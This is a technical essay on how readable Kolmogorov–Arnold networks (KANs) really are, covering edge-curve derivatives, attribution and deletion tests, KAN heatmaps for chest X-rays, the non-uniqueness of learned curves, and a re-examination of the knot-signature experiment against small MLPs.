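In a deeper KAN, the function that follows the sum is learned as well. The network for $f = \exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ showed earlier that the effect of changing $y$ depends on $x$. The reverse is also true. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by 1.72 if $y = 0$ and by 4.67 if $y = 1$, although the edge curve for $x$ is the same. Write $s$ for the hidden sum, $\phi$ for the edge function from $x$ and $\Phi$ for the last edge function. The rate at which the output changes with $x$ is then

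$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \Phi'(s)\,\phi'(x) = e^{s}\,\pi\cos(\pi x)$$

The plot for $x$ shows only $\phi'(x)$, the slope of its curve. The other factor in the output's derivative with respect to $x$ is the slope of the last curve at a point that depends on both inputs.

This network is still easy to read. The exponential always increases, so the curve for $x$ shows the direction of its effect at every $y$, and one more plot shows the size of that effect. Cheon and colleagues describe this form, a sum of curves passed through one more curve, as a generalised additive model with an unknown link. Statisticians were fitting such models long before KANs existed.

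With several hidden nodes, the effect of $x$ is a sum of such products, and the terms can have opposite signs:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \sum_q \Phi_q'(s_q)\,\phi_{q,x}'(x)$$

One of the earlier KANs for $xy$ computes $\tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$. Here the formula gives a derivative with respect to $x$ of $\tfrac12(x+y) - \tfrac12(x-y) = y$, so raising $x$ raises the output if $y$ is positive and lowers it if $y$ is negative. Both edges leaving $x$ carry the same rising straight line, so a reader can't tell from those two plots that raising $x$ can lower the output.

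The later edges are also harder to label. If $x$ were a distance and $y$ a time, the hidden sum in the running example would add the sine of a distance to the square of a time, so the input axis of the last curve would have no unit. A person can work out that the sum is the logarithm of the output, but only because the last curve is an exponential and there is just one hidden node.

A KAN can be restricted so that more of its parts correspond to known things. *Explainability by Design* (Pham, Chhibber and Kinnunen, 2026) describes a KAN that identifies which of 17 speech-synthesis systems produced a fake recording. Each input is the probability that the recording came from a particular component, such as a certain waveform generator, so the horizontal axes of the first curves have a known meaning. The connections follow documented links between components and systems. But another neural network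 estimates the input probabilities from the raw audio, and the KAN's curves don't show how.

### Averaging over the other inputs

Researchers often summarise a model with partial-dependence plots, which show one input's effect averaged over the others, as in the earlier example of $|x+y|$. These plots can capture most of the variation in a model's predictions and still be badly wrong about a particular one. If both inputs in the running example are independent and evenly spread from −1 to 1, the averaged curves for $x$ and $y$, added together, account for 92% of the variance of the output. But the curve for $x$ rises by 2.51 between $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$, which is 46% more than the output actually rises when $y = 0$ and 46% less than it rises when $y = 1$.

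*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues that explaining a complex model by adding up such curves loses the same information as training an additive model. The complex model can still use interactions between inputs to predict, but the reader doesn't see them. *TabKAN* (Eslamian, Aghaei and Cheng, 2025) shows the learned functions for two inputs of a credit dataset next to partial-dependence plots. The two sets of plots are on different scales, and the paper gives no measure of how well they agree.

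Cheon and colleagues found a case where the Kolmogorov–Arnold form does help. Their model, MJBoost, adds up many small units of the form $g(\sum_p \phi_p(x_p))$, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The software splits the whole model into one curve per input, one surface per pair of inputs, and a remainder that involves three or more inputs at once. To isolate each curve or surface, it averages over the other inputs. Each unit depends on the inputs only through the sum inside $g$, so this averaging requires only the distribution of the sum of the other inputs' $\phi_p$ curves. The software computes this almost exactly on a fine grid, without sampling. In an ordinary MLP, the same split requires averaging over many inputs together.

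On 35 standard regression tasks, the curves and surfaces together reproduced a median of 99.2% of the variance of MJBoost's predictions. Dropping the remainder raised the typical error by a median of 4.1%, but more than tripled the error on four tasks. In predicting the noise made by an aircraft wing, the full model had an error of 1.10 decibels, while the curves and surfaces alone had an error of 3.41. An EBM, which also uses only curves and pair surfaces, had an error of 1.55. So the readable part of a flexible model can be much less accurate than a model that was readable from the start.

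The method worked much better on house prices near Seattle. The full model had an error of $100,200, compared with $104,100 for the curves and surfaces alone and $105,300 for an EBM. A reader can find, for example, that enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds about $300,000 to the predicted price in the north of the county and $268,000 in the south. These plots are averages that the software derives from the trained curves, so the reader never has to look at an edge. The averaging treats the inputs as independent, so it includes houses with a southern postcode and a northern latitude.

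### Edges in a forecasting network

Mysore objected, in the passage quoted earlier, that plotting splines is not the same as explaining forecasts. A plot of an edge's spline doesn't show which past values activated the edge, whether later layers used its output, or whether the forecast would change without it. In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Mysore tries to answer all three questions for each edge.

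The network forecasts a series such as temperature from its last 336 values. An ordinary linear model makes a first forecast, and two KANs add corrections, one for the trend and one for what remains after removing it. A gate between 0 and 1 scales each correction, and a penalty pushes the gates towards 0 unless the KAN helps. On one dataset from electricity transformers, the KANs supplied only about 0.4% of the forecast by size, so the thousands of curves one could plot for that dataset would explain almost none of the forecast.

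Even the first edges don't receive raw measurements. The network cuts the 336 values into 41 overlapping patches of 16 steps and turns each patch into 32 numbers. That makes 1,312 inputs to the first KAN layer, and with 64 hidden nodes the layer has 83,968 edges. Mysore can trace an edge to a patch by counting. Input 1,299 belongs to patch 40, counting from zero, which covers the 16 most recent steps. To get from patches to single steps, Mysore first scores the edge's contribution to the forecast $\hat y$:

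$$C_e = \phi_e(z_e)\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $z_e$ is the edge's input and $a_e = \phi_e(z_e)$ is its output. The derivative measures how sensitive the forecast is to that output. The attribution to a past time step is the average size of the change in $C_e$ when the value at that step changes slightly.

Mysore tested this on an artificial series in which each value depends on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier. On average, the KAN attributions put one of the two correct steps among their top ten. Integrated gradients, a standard method that works on any neural network, found both. Mysore notes that integrated gradients had an advantage because it also traced the linear model, and this series is linear. The test also combined the scores of all the KAN's edges, so it doesn't show whether the attribution for any single edge was right.

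#### Three ways to intervene on an edge

The contribution score is only an estimate. In the running example at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, the sine edge's output is 1 and the sensitivity is 7.39, so its score is 7.39. Silencing the edge lowers the output by only 4.67. Mysore therefore proposes three direct interventions:

- set the edge's output to zero
- replace it with its average over the data
- remove the spline and keep the SiLU term

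The choice between the first two interventions can matter a lot. With the same evenly spread inputs as before, setting the $y^2$ edge to zero gives the running example a mean squared error of 1.00, while setting it to its average value of one third gives 0.52. Nearly half the error from zeroing the edge therefore comes from losing a constant that doesn't depend on $y$. Mysore defines the replacement by the average but reports results only for the other two interventions, so some of the effects below may also come from losing a constant.

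Mysore tests a ranking of edges by deleting more and more of them from the top of the list and measuring the forecasting error. If the ranking is good, this should increase the error more than random deletion does, and deleting from the bottom should increase it least. The main ranking uses an edge's range, the difference between the highest and lowest points of its curve over its grid. The table shows the results on weather data, along with those of two tests that hide past values instead of deleting edges.

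| Change | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Delete 50 random edges | None detectable |
| Delete the 50 edges with the largest range | 0.15% |
| Delete the top 1,000 edges | About 1.4% |
| Delete the top 5,000 edges | About 2.4% |
| Remove both KANs | 6.9% |
| Hide 5 random time steps | 3% |
| Hide the 5 steps that integrated gradients rank highest | 104% |

The top-ranked edges clearly matter more than random ones, and this result held up when Mysore retrained the network from other starting points. It did not hold up on a dataset of physiological signals, where the effect was not statistically significant. But the top 50 edges account for only about 2% of what the KANs contribute on weather data and about 0.2% on solar-power data, even though removing the KANs from the solar-power model raises its error by half. These shares are small partly because the deletions covered only the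 first layer of one of the two KANs.

Mysore also shows three of the highest-ranked weather edges, whose curves look equally worth explaining. One is S-shaped, one oscillates and one has a kink. Deleting the S-shaped or the oscillating edge alone changed the error by less than a thousandth of a percent, and deleting the oscillating one slightly reduced it. Deleting the edge with the kink alone raised the error as much as deleting the top five edges together.

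A reader would need to understand about 1,000 curves to cover a fifth of the KANs' effect on the weather forecast. *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) finds the same difficulty in image classifiers and calls edge-by-edge analysis "impractical at scale". Larger networks in that study did not learn a correspondingly wider variety of curves, so a reader might be able to group similar ones and study fewer shapes. However, two identical curves can still have opposite effects on the output.

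#### How much the learned shape matters

Removing only the splines from the top 20 weather edges did 41% as much damage as silencing those edges completely. This is good evidence that the learned shapes matter to the forecast. It also suggests that much of the edges' effect remains when only a scaled SiLU is left, a function that an MLP can use just as well. The share was 6% on the transformer data, but those edges had too small an effect for the percentage to mean much.

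Mysore also built a version of the network with MLPs in place of the KANs. The KAN version had lower error on five of the eight datasets and the MLP version on the other three, with differences of at most 0.004. Mysore concludes that the KAN is valuable for its interpretability, since an MLP has no edge functions to plot or strip of their splines. But researchers can rank and silence an MLP's neurons in the same way, and Mysore doesn't report trying this. The experiment shows that researchers can test KAN edges, but not that these tests explain more of the forecast than the same tests on neurons would. The most informative result in the table is that hiding five time steps doubles the error, and the method that produced it doesn't need edge functions.

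#### A ranking that ignored the data

Mysore compared ranking edges by range, which uses no data, with ranking them by the average size of the contribution score $C_e$. Deleting the top 50 weather edges by range did 20 times as much damage as deleting the top 50 by contribution score. Mysore takes this as evidence that range is a strong guide to importance in spline KANs.

The result is surprising, because a curve's range includes parts of the grid that the data may never reach and doesn't reflect anything that happens after the edge. But the comparison wasn't fair, because Mysore calculated contribution scores for only 200 edges that had passed an earlier filter. The three high-range edges described above were not among them, so the data-weighted ranking couldn't have chosen them however important they were.

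The score also adds up an edge's effects on all the forecast steps before taking the absolute value, so an edge that raises tomorrow's forecast and lowers the next day's by the same amount scores zero. A fair test would score every edge both ways and keep the forecast steps separate. This should be practical, because all the edges into a node share the same sensitivity and the first hidden layer has only 64 nodes.

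### Heatmaps for chest X-rays

In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) used KANs to explain diagnoses from chest X-rays. They started with two kinds of pretrained image network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The last part of each network, called the head, was an MLP that turned image features into a score for each diagnosis. They replaced this head with one of three kinds of KAN and froze the rest of the network.

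Their explanation is a heatmap called KAN-Map. The image network produces features for each region of the X-ray. KAN-Map passes each region's features through the trained head separately and colours the region by the resulting score for the diagnosis, with negative scores set to zero. The researchers compared it with Grad-CAM, which estimates each region's importance from gradients, and, for the transformer, with an attention-based method.

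The table gives their results for the ResNet. Faithfulness compares how the model's confidence changes as the highlighted regions are removed and restored. Concentration is the share of a heatmap's intensity in its brightest 10% of pixels.

| Head | Faithfulness, Grad-CAM | Faithfulness, KAN-Map | Concentration, Grad-CAM | Concentration, KAN-Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.91 | Not tested | 27% | Not tested |
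| Spline KAN | 3.89 | 9.12 | 28% | 57% |
| Rational KAN | 5.55 | 9.79 | 26% | 43% |
| Grouped KAN | 3.09 | 9.30 | 34% | 57% |

KAN-Map scored far higher than Grad-CAM on both measures. It runs the head on one region at a time without inspecting any spline, so the same procedure could be run with an MLP head. Shailya and colleagues credit the learned splines for the higher scores, but they didn't test an MLP head this way. The Grad-CAM column gives the fairest comparison of the heads because only the head changes. In that column, one KAN was more faithful than the original head, one was about equal and one was worse.

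The heatmaps were not very accurate either. The researchers compared them with boxes drawn around the abnormalities and divided the area of overlap by the total area covered by the two, so a perfect match scores 1. The best KAN-Map score was 0.079, compared with 0.067 for the best map from the original transformer. If the map and the box were the same size, a score of 0.079 would mean that about 15% of each overlapped the other.

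Such a map may also not explain the diagnosis. A ResNet normally averages its features over all regions before passing them to the head. If the head is linear, the average of the regions' scores equals the score for the whole image, but this no longer holds if the head uses curves. Suppose the head computes $z^2$ and an image has two regions with feature values of 1 and −1. The average feature is 0, so the image's score is 0, but KAN-Map gives both regions a score of 1 and colours them as strong support.

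Shailya and colleagues then gave the X-ray, the heatmap and the diagnosis to LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, and asked it to justify the diagnosis. Its reports matched the reference explanations about 23% better with KAN-Map than with gradient-based maps. This score measures agreement with clinical records. LLaVA had the diagnosis but no access to the KAN's internal workings, so it could write a medically sound report that had little to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

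### Evidence from human readers

No published study appears to have tested whether people can use KAN plots to predict or correct a model's outputs. Shailya and colleagues plan an evaluation with clinicians but haven't reported one. De Luca, Di Nardo and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic and Post-hoc Interpretability of Gaussian-Based Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, describe a three-layer KAN for house prices as "partly readable, edge by edge". *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) argues that a biologist could compare one curve from a model of yeast proteins directly with what biologists know. That is plausible for a first-layer curve with a measured quantity on its axis, but the paper doesn't report a biologist doing this.

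*KANLab* (Niehaus, Rawiel and Krumnack, 2026) presents a browser-based teaching tool that lets users drag points on an edge curve, switch edges off and watch the predictions change. The tool omits the SiLU term and the scale factors so that each curve corresponds directly to its control points. The paper reports no test of what users learn. The tool shows that further training can undo a correction made to a KAN by hand, so a lasting correction would require freezing the edge or changing the training data.

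Studies of other explanation methods suggest that asking people what they think of the plots wouldn't be enough to show whether the plots explain the model accurately. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four experienced clinicians compared two kinds of explanation for 50 episodes of patient data. By majority vote, they preferred the new method's medical reasoning in 39 episodes and the older method's in 4, but 42 episodes were ties when they judged which explanation was more faithful to the model. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) surveyed seven radiologists about their trust and also had them mark the important regions of images themselves, so that their marks could be compared with the model's heatmaps.

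The most useful studies measure what people can do with an explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates people's belief that an explanation would improve their diagnoses from their measured accuracy with and without AI support. Researchers could test KANs by training a KAN and an MLP to the same accuracy, giving one group of people the KAN's edge curves and another group the best available explanation of the MLP, and asking both groups to predict how changing an input would change the output. The KAN would need a hidden layer, because a neural additive model can supply the same plots as a single-layer KAN.

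## One function, many sets of edge curves

Someone who reads every curve in a KAN correctly may still learn little about the data, because another KAN with the same outputs can have different curves. The two formulas for multiplication given earlier, which both fit a network of shape [2,2,1], are a simple case. One subtracts a sum of squares, and the other is a difference of squares:

$$xy = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x^2+y^2) \qquad\qquad xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

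At $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the hidden nodes of the sum-of-squares network hold 5 and 13. Its outer edges turn these into 12.5 and −6.5, which add up to 6. The difference-of-squares network holds 5 and 1, and its outer edges give 6.25 and −0.25, which also add up to 6. The inventors of KANs got the sum of squares by training and pruning a [2,5,1] network, and used the difference of squares when they designed networks by hand.

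Each formula belongs to a larger family. In the sum-of-squares network, the edge from the second hidden node to the output is a straight line, so this node only passes on a sum of two curves. One can add any multiple of $x + y$ to that sum and cancel it in the other node's outgoing curve. For every number $c$,

$$xy = \left[\tfrac12(x+y)^2 + c(x+y)\right] - \tfrac12\left[(x^2+2cx) + (y^2+2cy)\right]$$

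Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1. With $c = 0$, the edge from $x$ to the second node falls until $x = 0$ and then rises. With $c = 1$ it only rises, from −1 to 3, and with $c = -1$ it only falls, from 3 to −1. A plot of this edge could therefore show a turning point at zero, a steady rise or a steady fall, even though the network computes the same product in all three cases.

The difference of squares has a similar freedom. For every $t$ other than zero,

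$$xy = \frac{(x+ty)^2 - (x-ty)^2}{4t}$$

With $t = 2$, the hidden values at $x = 3$ and $y = 2$ are 7 and −1, and the output is (49 − 1)/8 = 6. The lines leaving $y$ are now twice as steep as the lines leaving $x$, although swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change their product.

### Shifting and rescaling the curves

These families depend on special properties of multiplication, but every hidden node in a KAN allows two simpler changes. Earlier examples rescaled and shifted the curves of the three-edge network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$, whose hidden sum is $s = \sin(\pi x) + y^2$. In general, one can multiply both inner curves by any number $a$ except zero and add any constants $b_1$ and $b_2$. The hidden sum becomes $u = as + b_1 + b_2$, and the last edge can recover $s$ by subtracting the constants and dividing by $a$:

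$$\tilde\phi_1(x) = a\sin(\pi x) + b_1, \qquad \tilde\phi_2(y) = ay^2 + b_2, \qquad \tilde\Phi(u) = \exp\left(\frac{u - b_1 - b_2}{a}\right)$$

The multiplier can also be negative. With $a = -1$, the sine flips upside down, the parabola opens downwards, and the last curve falls where it used to rise.

The last edge's grid has to move and stretch with the hidden sum. An edge made only of splines can then reproduce all these changes exactly. A standard edge also has a SiLU term, which doesn't stretch, so the spline has to make up for the difference. A change of sign can still be reproduced exactly, because $\mathrm{silu}(-u) = \mathrm{silu}(u) - u$ and a spline can represent the linear term $-u$.

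Rescaling changes the magnitude scores that the original pruning method uses. The table gives the average magnitude of each edge in four networks that compute the same function, with both inputs evenly spread between −1 and 1.

| Network | Sine edge | Parabola edge | Last edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original curves | 0.637 | 0.333 | 1.85 |
| Inner curves doubled | 1.27 | 0.667 | 1.85 |
| 3 added to the parabola | 0.637 | 3.33 | 1.85 |
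| Inner curves divided by 100 | 0.0064 | 0.0033 | 1.85 |

Adding a constant to the parabola makes it look five times as important as the sine. Dividing the inner curves by 100 lowers the hidden node's incoming score below the default threshold of 0.01, so automatic pruning would delete the only hidden node. The magnitude penalty also pushes training toward smaller inner curves, because they reduce the penalty and making the last curve steeper doesn't increase it.

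Attribution scores avoid this problem because they depend on ratios of standard deviations, which neither rescaling nor added constants affect. In every row of the table, the sine edge scores 0.92 and the parabola edge 0.39. But the scores still depend on the choice of $t$ in the difference of squares. With the same evenly spread inputs, $y$ scores twice as high as $x$ when $t = 2$ and half as high when $t = \tfrac12$.

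### When the curves are unique

Liu, Chatzi and Lai, in the paper on convergence rates that they first posted in September 2025 and later revised, work out how much of this freedom one can remove. They study KANs with one hidden layer and treat each hidden node, together with its incoming and outgoing edges, as a unit. With $Q$ units and $d$ inputs, the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} g_q\big(\psi_{q1}(x_1) + \cdots + \psi_{qd}(x_d)\big)$$

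Centring the curves, by shifting each one so that it averages zero, removes the arbitrary constants. It doesn't make the curves unique, because the freedom of scale described in the first section remains.

In special cases, the edge curves can vary even more. If the network has only one input, any function that always rises or always falls can reshape the inner curve, and the outer curve can reverse the change. For example, for positive $x$, $x^6$ is both $(x^2)^3$ and $(x^3)^2$. The relativistic-energy example in an earlier section had this problem, and the researchers could read the second curve only after fixing the first as a square. If several units have straight-line outer curves, their inner curves can also change in any way that keeps the total the same.

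Their positive result applies to a single unit with at least two inputs. Suppose two of these single-unit networks compute the same function and all their curves are continuous. Suppose also that at least two of the first network's inner curves are not constant, and that each outer curve either always rises or always falls. Then the inner curves of one network are scaled and shifted copies of the other's, with the same scale for every input. If one centres the curves and fixes the overall size of the inner ones, the two networks can differ only by a change of sign.

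The proof relies on the fact that a unit adds its inputs' contributions. Because neither outer curve ever turns back, each output corresponds to exactly one hidden sum in each network. The second network's hidden sum must therefore be some function $h$ of the first's. Write $u$ and $v$ for what two of the inputs contribute to the first sum, and hold any other inputs still. The second network also adds one contribution per input, so

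$$h(u+v) = A(u) + B(v)$$

for some functions $A$ and $B$, apart from constants. Raising $u$ by a fixed amount must then change $h$ by the same amount whatever $v$ is, and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines.

This result supports the usual reading of the three-edge example. Any KAN of shape [2,1,1] that computes $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ with an outer curve that always rises or always falls must have a sine and a parabola on its first two edges. But the theorem requires the two networks to agree for every combination of inputs, so it does not apply when one input determines another, as in the earlier example of a network given both an object's speed and a factor calculated from that speed.

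For two or more units, Liu, Chatzi and Lai leave the question open and note that a proof would have to rule out straight-line relations between the hidden sums. Multiplication shows why, because $x + 2y$ is a weighted sum of $x + y$ and $x - y$. The networks with $t = 1$ and $t = 2$ compute the same product, and for inputs between −1 and 1 the inner curves of both already average zero. Rescaling whole nodes cannot turn one network into the other. A uniqueness theorem therefore cannot cover every KAN with two units, and it is not yet known which ones it could cover.

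#### A fit that converges while its curves do not

The same paper proves that a KAN's predictions can become steadily more accurate as the amount of data grows. If the true function has the right form and its component curves have $r$ derivatives, the expected squared error of the best-fitting network shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2r/(2r+1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. For $r = 2$ the exponent is 0.8, so ten times as much data divides this bound by about six, ignoring the logarithm.

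The curves need not become more accurate at the same rate as the predictions. Liu, Chatzi and Lai prove this using the change of sign, because their fitting method limits the size of the curves, which rules out unlimited rescaling. For every dataset, each best-fitting network has a counterpart that makes the same predictions with its inner curves upside down and its outer curve mirrored. Training could produce one version on 1,000 examples, the other on 10,000 and the first again on 100,000. The predictions would keep improving while the inner curves kept flipping over. Averaging the curves would not help, since a sine and an upside-down sine average to a flat line, as though the input had no effect.

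Adding layers allows larger changes to the edge curves. Ismailov proves that deep KANs can approximate any continuous function even if every edge is either a straight line or a copy of one fixed curve, as long as that curve isn't a straight line. A network whose only curved edges are parabolas could therefore approximate the running example. It would need more layers, and it would contain no sine or exponential.

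*Kolmogorov–Arnold stability for discontinuous functions* (2026) extends a related result about the original theorem, where the inner functions are the same for every target. Even if a continuous, reversible map chosen from a countable collection distorts the hidden values, a suitable outer function can compensate and still reproduce the target. The result shows only that such functions exist, and training may never find them.

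### The same freedoms in an MLP

*A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proves that KANs share one of the symmetries of MLPs: reordering the nodes of a hidden layer, together with their edges, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of five nodes has 120 possible orders, and a layer of 64 has about $10^{89}$. The result holds for any family of edge functions, including splines.

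The researchers used this symmetry to design a network that takes trained KANs as input. It represents each KAN as a graph, so the order of the hidden nodes doesn't matter, and it outperformed methods that read the parameters as one long list. Reordering the nodes doesn't make a KAN harder for a person to read, because every curve is still there. But the third hidden node in one trained network doesn't necessarily correspond to the third hidden node in another.

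Rescaling is more restricted in an MLP than in a KAN because the MLP's nonlinear function is fixed. A ReLU neuron allows only the positive rescaling described earlier, and a tanh neuron allows only a change of sign. Neither can undo an arbitrary shift of its input, but a KAN's outgoing curves can.

A [2,5,1] KAN with pure spline edges has 19 numbers that can be chosen freely without changing the function it computes: a constant for each of the ten inner curves, a scale for each of the five hidden nodes, and constants for four of the five outer curves. A ReLU MLP of the same shape has five such numbers, all of them scales.

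Like KANs, MLPs can represent the same function in many ways. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute $x + y$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)$, or four neurons can represent $x$ and $y$ separately. This is a more serious problem for KANs because people read individual edge curves as findings, which hardly anyone does with individual weights.

### Agreement between random seeds

There is little direct evidence on how often training from different random starting points, called seeds, produces the same curves. Alves and Vicente trained the same small language model from three seeds. In each model, between 88.25% and 88.43% of the edges were clearly nonlinear, and about 0.45% were inactive. But these percentages could match even if no individual curve did. An edge in one model also has no obvious counterpart in another, because renumbering the 384 coordinates throughout a transformer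 doesn't change what it computes.

Results from image classifiers give some reason to expect that networks trained from different seeds will learn different edge curves. In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, several edges of a polynomial KAN kept their main shape through training. The researchers used the same seed for three dataset sizes, so all three networks started from the same curves. A different seed would have produced different starting shapes, some of which would presumably also have survived.

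*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) compared 468 seeds for a KAN with roughly 300 for an MLP. The MLP's accuracy varied little, while some seeds gave KANs with very large errors. The experiment did not compare curves, but networks with such different errors can't compute the same function, so their curves must differ by more than a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged.

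Learned curves should agree most when the network has the least freedom. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients* (2025) studies Kronecker coefficients, which are whole numbers that arise in algebra and are hard to calculate. The researchers trained single-edge KANs to predict whether a coefficient was zero, using a separate network for each problem size from 6 to 14. All the curves looked similar. A single-edge network has no other curve that could offset changes in the first, so this similarity probably reflects the problem.

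Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Functional anatomy of Pythia-Herwig differences with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, took more care over seeds. The task was to tell which of two programs had simulated a particle collision, based on eight measurements. The main network was an additive KAN of shape [8,1], in which only the constant offsets of the curves are arbitrary. Chattopadhyay called this a "gauge-like freedom" and removed it by centring each curve. He trained the network from five seeds and analysed each set of curves separately before summarising the results, so that differences between seeds remained visible.

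Chattopadhyay also trained a deeper network of shape [8,4,1] to check whether the additive one had missed much. The two networks were trained independently, so Chattopadhyay does not interpret the difference between their outputs as the effect of interactions between measurements.

To measure how well two KANs with hidden layers agree, researchers would have to pair up their hidden nodes, centre and rescale the curves, match their signs and calculate the correlations. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. A low correlation wouldn't mean that either network was wrong. For example, the sum-of-squares networks with $c = 0$ and $c = 1$ both compute $xy$, but their edges from $x$ to the second node have a correlation of only 0.25.

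### Choosing one set of curves

A defender of KANs might reply that we can make the choice of curves less arbitrary by normalising them, penalising complicated ones and keeping the network small. And if several correct decompositions remain, the reader may learn something from each.

Normalising handles shifts, scales and signs well, and it can be done after training without reducing accuracy. Some facts can be read from the curves without normalising. In a network with one hidden node, the ratio of the slopes of two inner curves equals the ratio of the two inputs' effects on the output, because the slope of the outer curve cancels. In the running example this ratio is $\pi\cos(\pi x)/(2y)$. At $x = 0$ and $y = 0.5$, a small change in $x$ has about 3.14 times the effect of an equal change in $y$, however the curves are shifted or scaled.

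Small shapes help even more when one hidden node is enough. A [2,1,1] network can multiply positive inputs by computing $\exp(\log x + \log y)$. At $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, the logarithms are 1.099 and 0.693, and the exponential of their sum is 6. By the uniqueness theorem, any other network of this shape with a steadily rising or falling outer curve must also use logarithms. This result depends on allowing only one hidden node. If the inputs can also be negative, one node can't compute the product, and a network with two again has many solutions.

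The smallest network may not fit the data best either. In the Kronecker study, networks with one hidden layer used only one hidden node after pruning, but networks with a second hidden layer were more accurate. Spare units can also increase error. When Liu, Chatzi and Lai added an unnecessary multiplying unit to a KAN that already had the right form, the squared error was typically 5.6 times as large.

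A penalty can select one decomposition over another, but which one it selects depends on the penalty. When the first-layer curves of the difference-of-squares networks are scaled so that their magnitudes have the same total, going from $t = 1$ to $t = 2$ raises the total magnitude of the last layer by 0.083 and lowers the entropy of the first by 0.057. If the two terms have equal weight, the penalty is lower for the $t = 1$ network, which treats $x$ and $y$ alike. With an entropy weight of 2, the default in the first KAN software, it is lower for the $t = 2$ network, which makes $y$ look twice as important as $x$.

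Smoothness is another possible criterion. *KANs need curvature* (2026) proposes a curvature penalty that steers training towards smoother edge functions. In this example, a simple penalty on how sharply the outer curves bend would favour $t = 1$, if we first fix the overall size of each node's inner slopes. That is the more sensible answer here, but we know this only because we already know the function is multiplication.

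A function can have several correct decompositions, and each can help someone understand it. Before electronic calculators, people multiplied with tables of quarter squares, which use the difference of squares, and with slide rules, which add logarithms. Both methods rest on true facts about multiplication, and a KAN that revealed either fact would teach something to a person who didn't know it. Other decompositions also matter little to someone who wants to edit or debug one particular network, since that network computes with its own curves.

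This matters if someone reads a curve as evidence about the data. In the sum-of-squares network for $xy$, a turning point at $x = 0$ disappears when $c$ changes, so it isn't evidence of a threshold in nature. Training from several seeds can reveal some of these arbitrary features. However, runs with the same shape, grid and penalty may all produce the same one, so a feature is more convincing if it also remains when those settings change.

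## What scientists have learned by reading these networks

Liu and colleagues tried two problems to see whether reading a KAN could help with real research, one about knots and the other about electrons in irregular materials. Other researchers had already found answers to both, so we can compare the KAN results with those answers.

### Predicting the signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. The signature is an algebraic invariant, and for a knot it is always an even integer. Other invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot.

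In 2021 a team at DeepMind trained an MLP to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* reports that the network was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for chance. This convinced the team that the algebra and the geometry were related, and the mathematicians on the project later proved a theorem about the relationship.

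Liu and colleagues gave the same task to a KAN of shape [17,1,14], with 17 invariants as inputs and one output for each of 14 possible signatures. Each input passes through its own curve, and the results are added to give a single hidden value. Another 14 curves turn that value into a score for each signature. They report that the KAN was right 81.6% of the time with about 200 parameters, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP with about 300,000.

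Soon after the paper appeared, Shi Lab at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters could reach about 80%, and Liu and colleagues added a note saying so. The lab's code page, *CompactNet* (SHI-Labs, 2024), lists results for many MLP sizes, some of which are in this table.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's MLP, as first reported | 190,214 | 78% |
| The same design, trained again | 190,214 | 81.38% |
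| MLP with two layers of 50 neurons | 4,164 | 87.15% |
| MLP with two layers of 5 neurons | 204 | 82.19% |
| KAN of shape [17,1,14] | about 200 | 81.6% |
| MLP with one layer of 3 neurons | 110 | 82.42% |
| MLP with one layer of 2 neurons | 78 | 80.85% |

The figure of 60 parameters is plausible, although the smallest network on the page has 78. That network still scored 80.23% when it received only the most relevant inputs, and with three inputs it would need 50 parameters.

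These results remove both of the KAN's apparent advantages. When SHI-Labs retrained DeepMind's large MLP, its accuracy came within 0.3 percentage points of the KAN's, and MLPs smaller than the KAN did about as well. That large MLP was much bigger than the problem required. For interpretability, the fair comparison is between a KAN with 31 curves and an MLP with two or three neurons, whose weights would also fit on one page.

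### Which measurements mattered

In Liu and colleagues' diagram of the network, the darkest edge came from the real part of a complex number called the meridional translation. The edges from its imaginary part and from another invariant, the longitudinal translation, were fainter, and the other inputs seemed to matter little. A new KAN given only these three inputs was right 78.2% of the time.

DeepMind had already found the same three inputs using an ordinary MLP. The team measured how much a small change in each input changed the prediction error, and averaged the size of this effect over all the knots. An MLP trained on only the three inputs with the largest average effect did as well as the original.

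Liu overstated the case in Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* by saying that showing how a knot's signature relates to its other invariants is something "MLPs can't do at all". Three years earlier, attribution on an MLP had picked out the right inputs and led to a theorem. The KAN added a curve for each input, but a neural additive model would have done that too.

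The two studies reached different results about which of the three inputs matters most. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepMind found that the signature depends mainly on the imaginary part of the meridional translation, while the KAN depended mainly on the real part. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on one input at a time. The real part gave 65.0% accuracy, and the imaginary part gave 43.8%.

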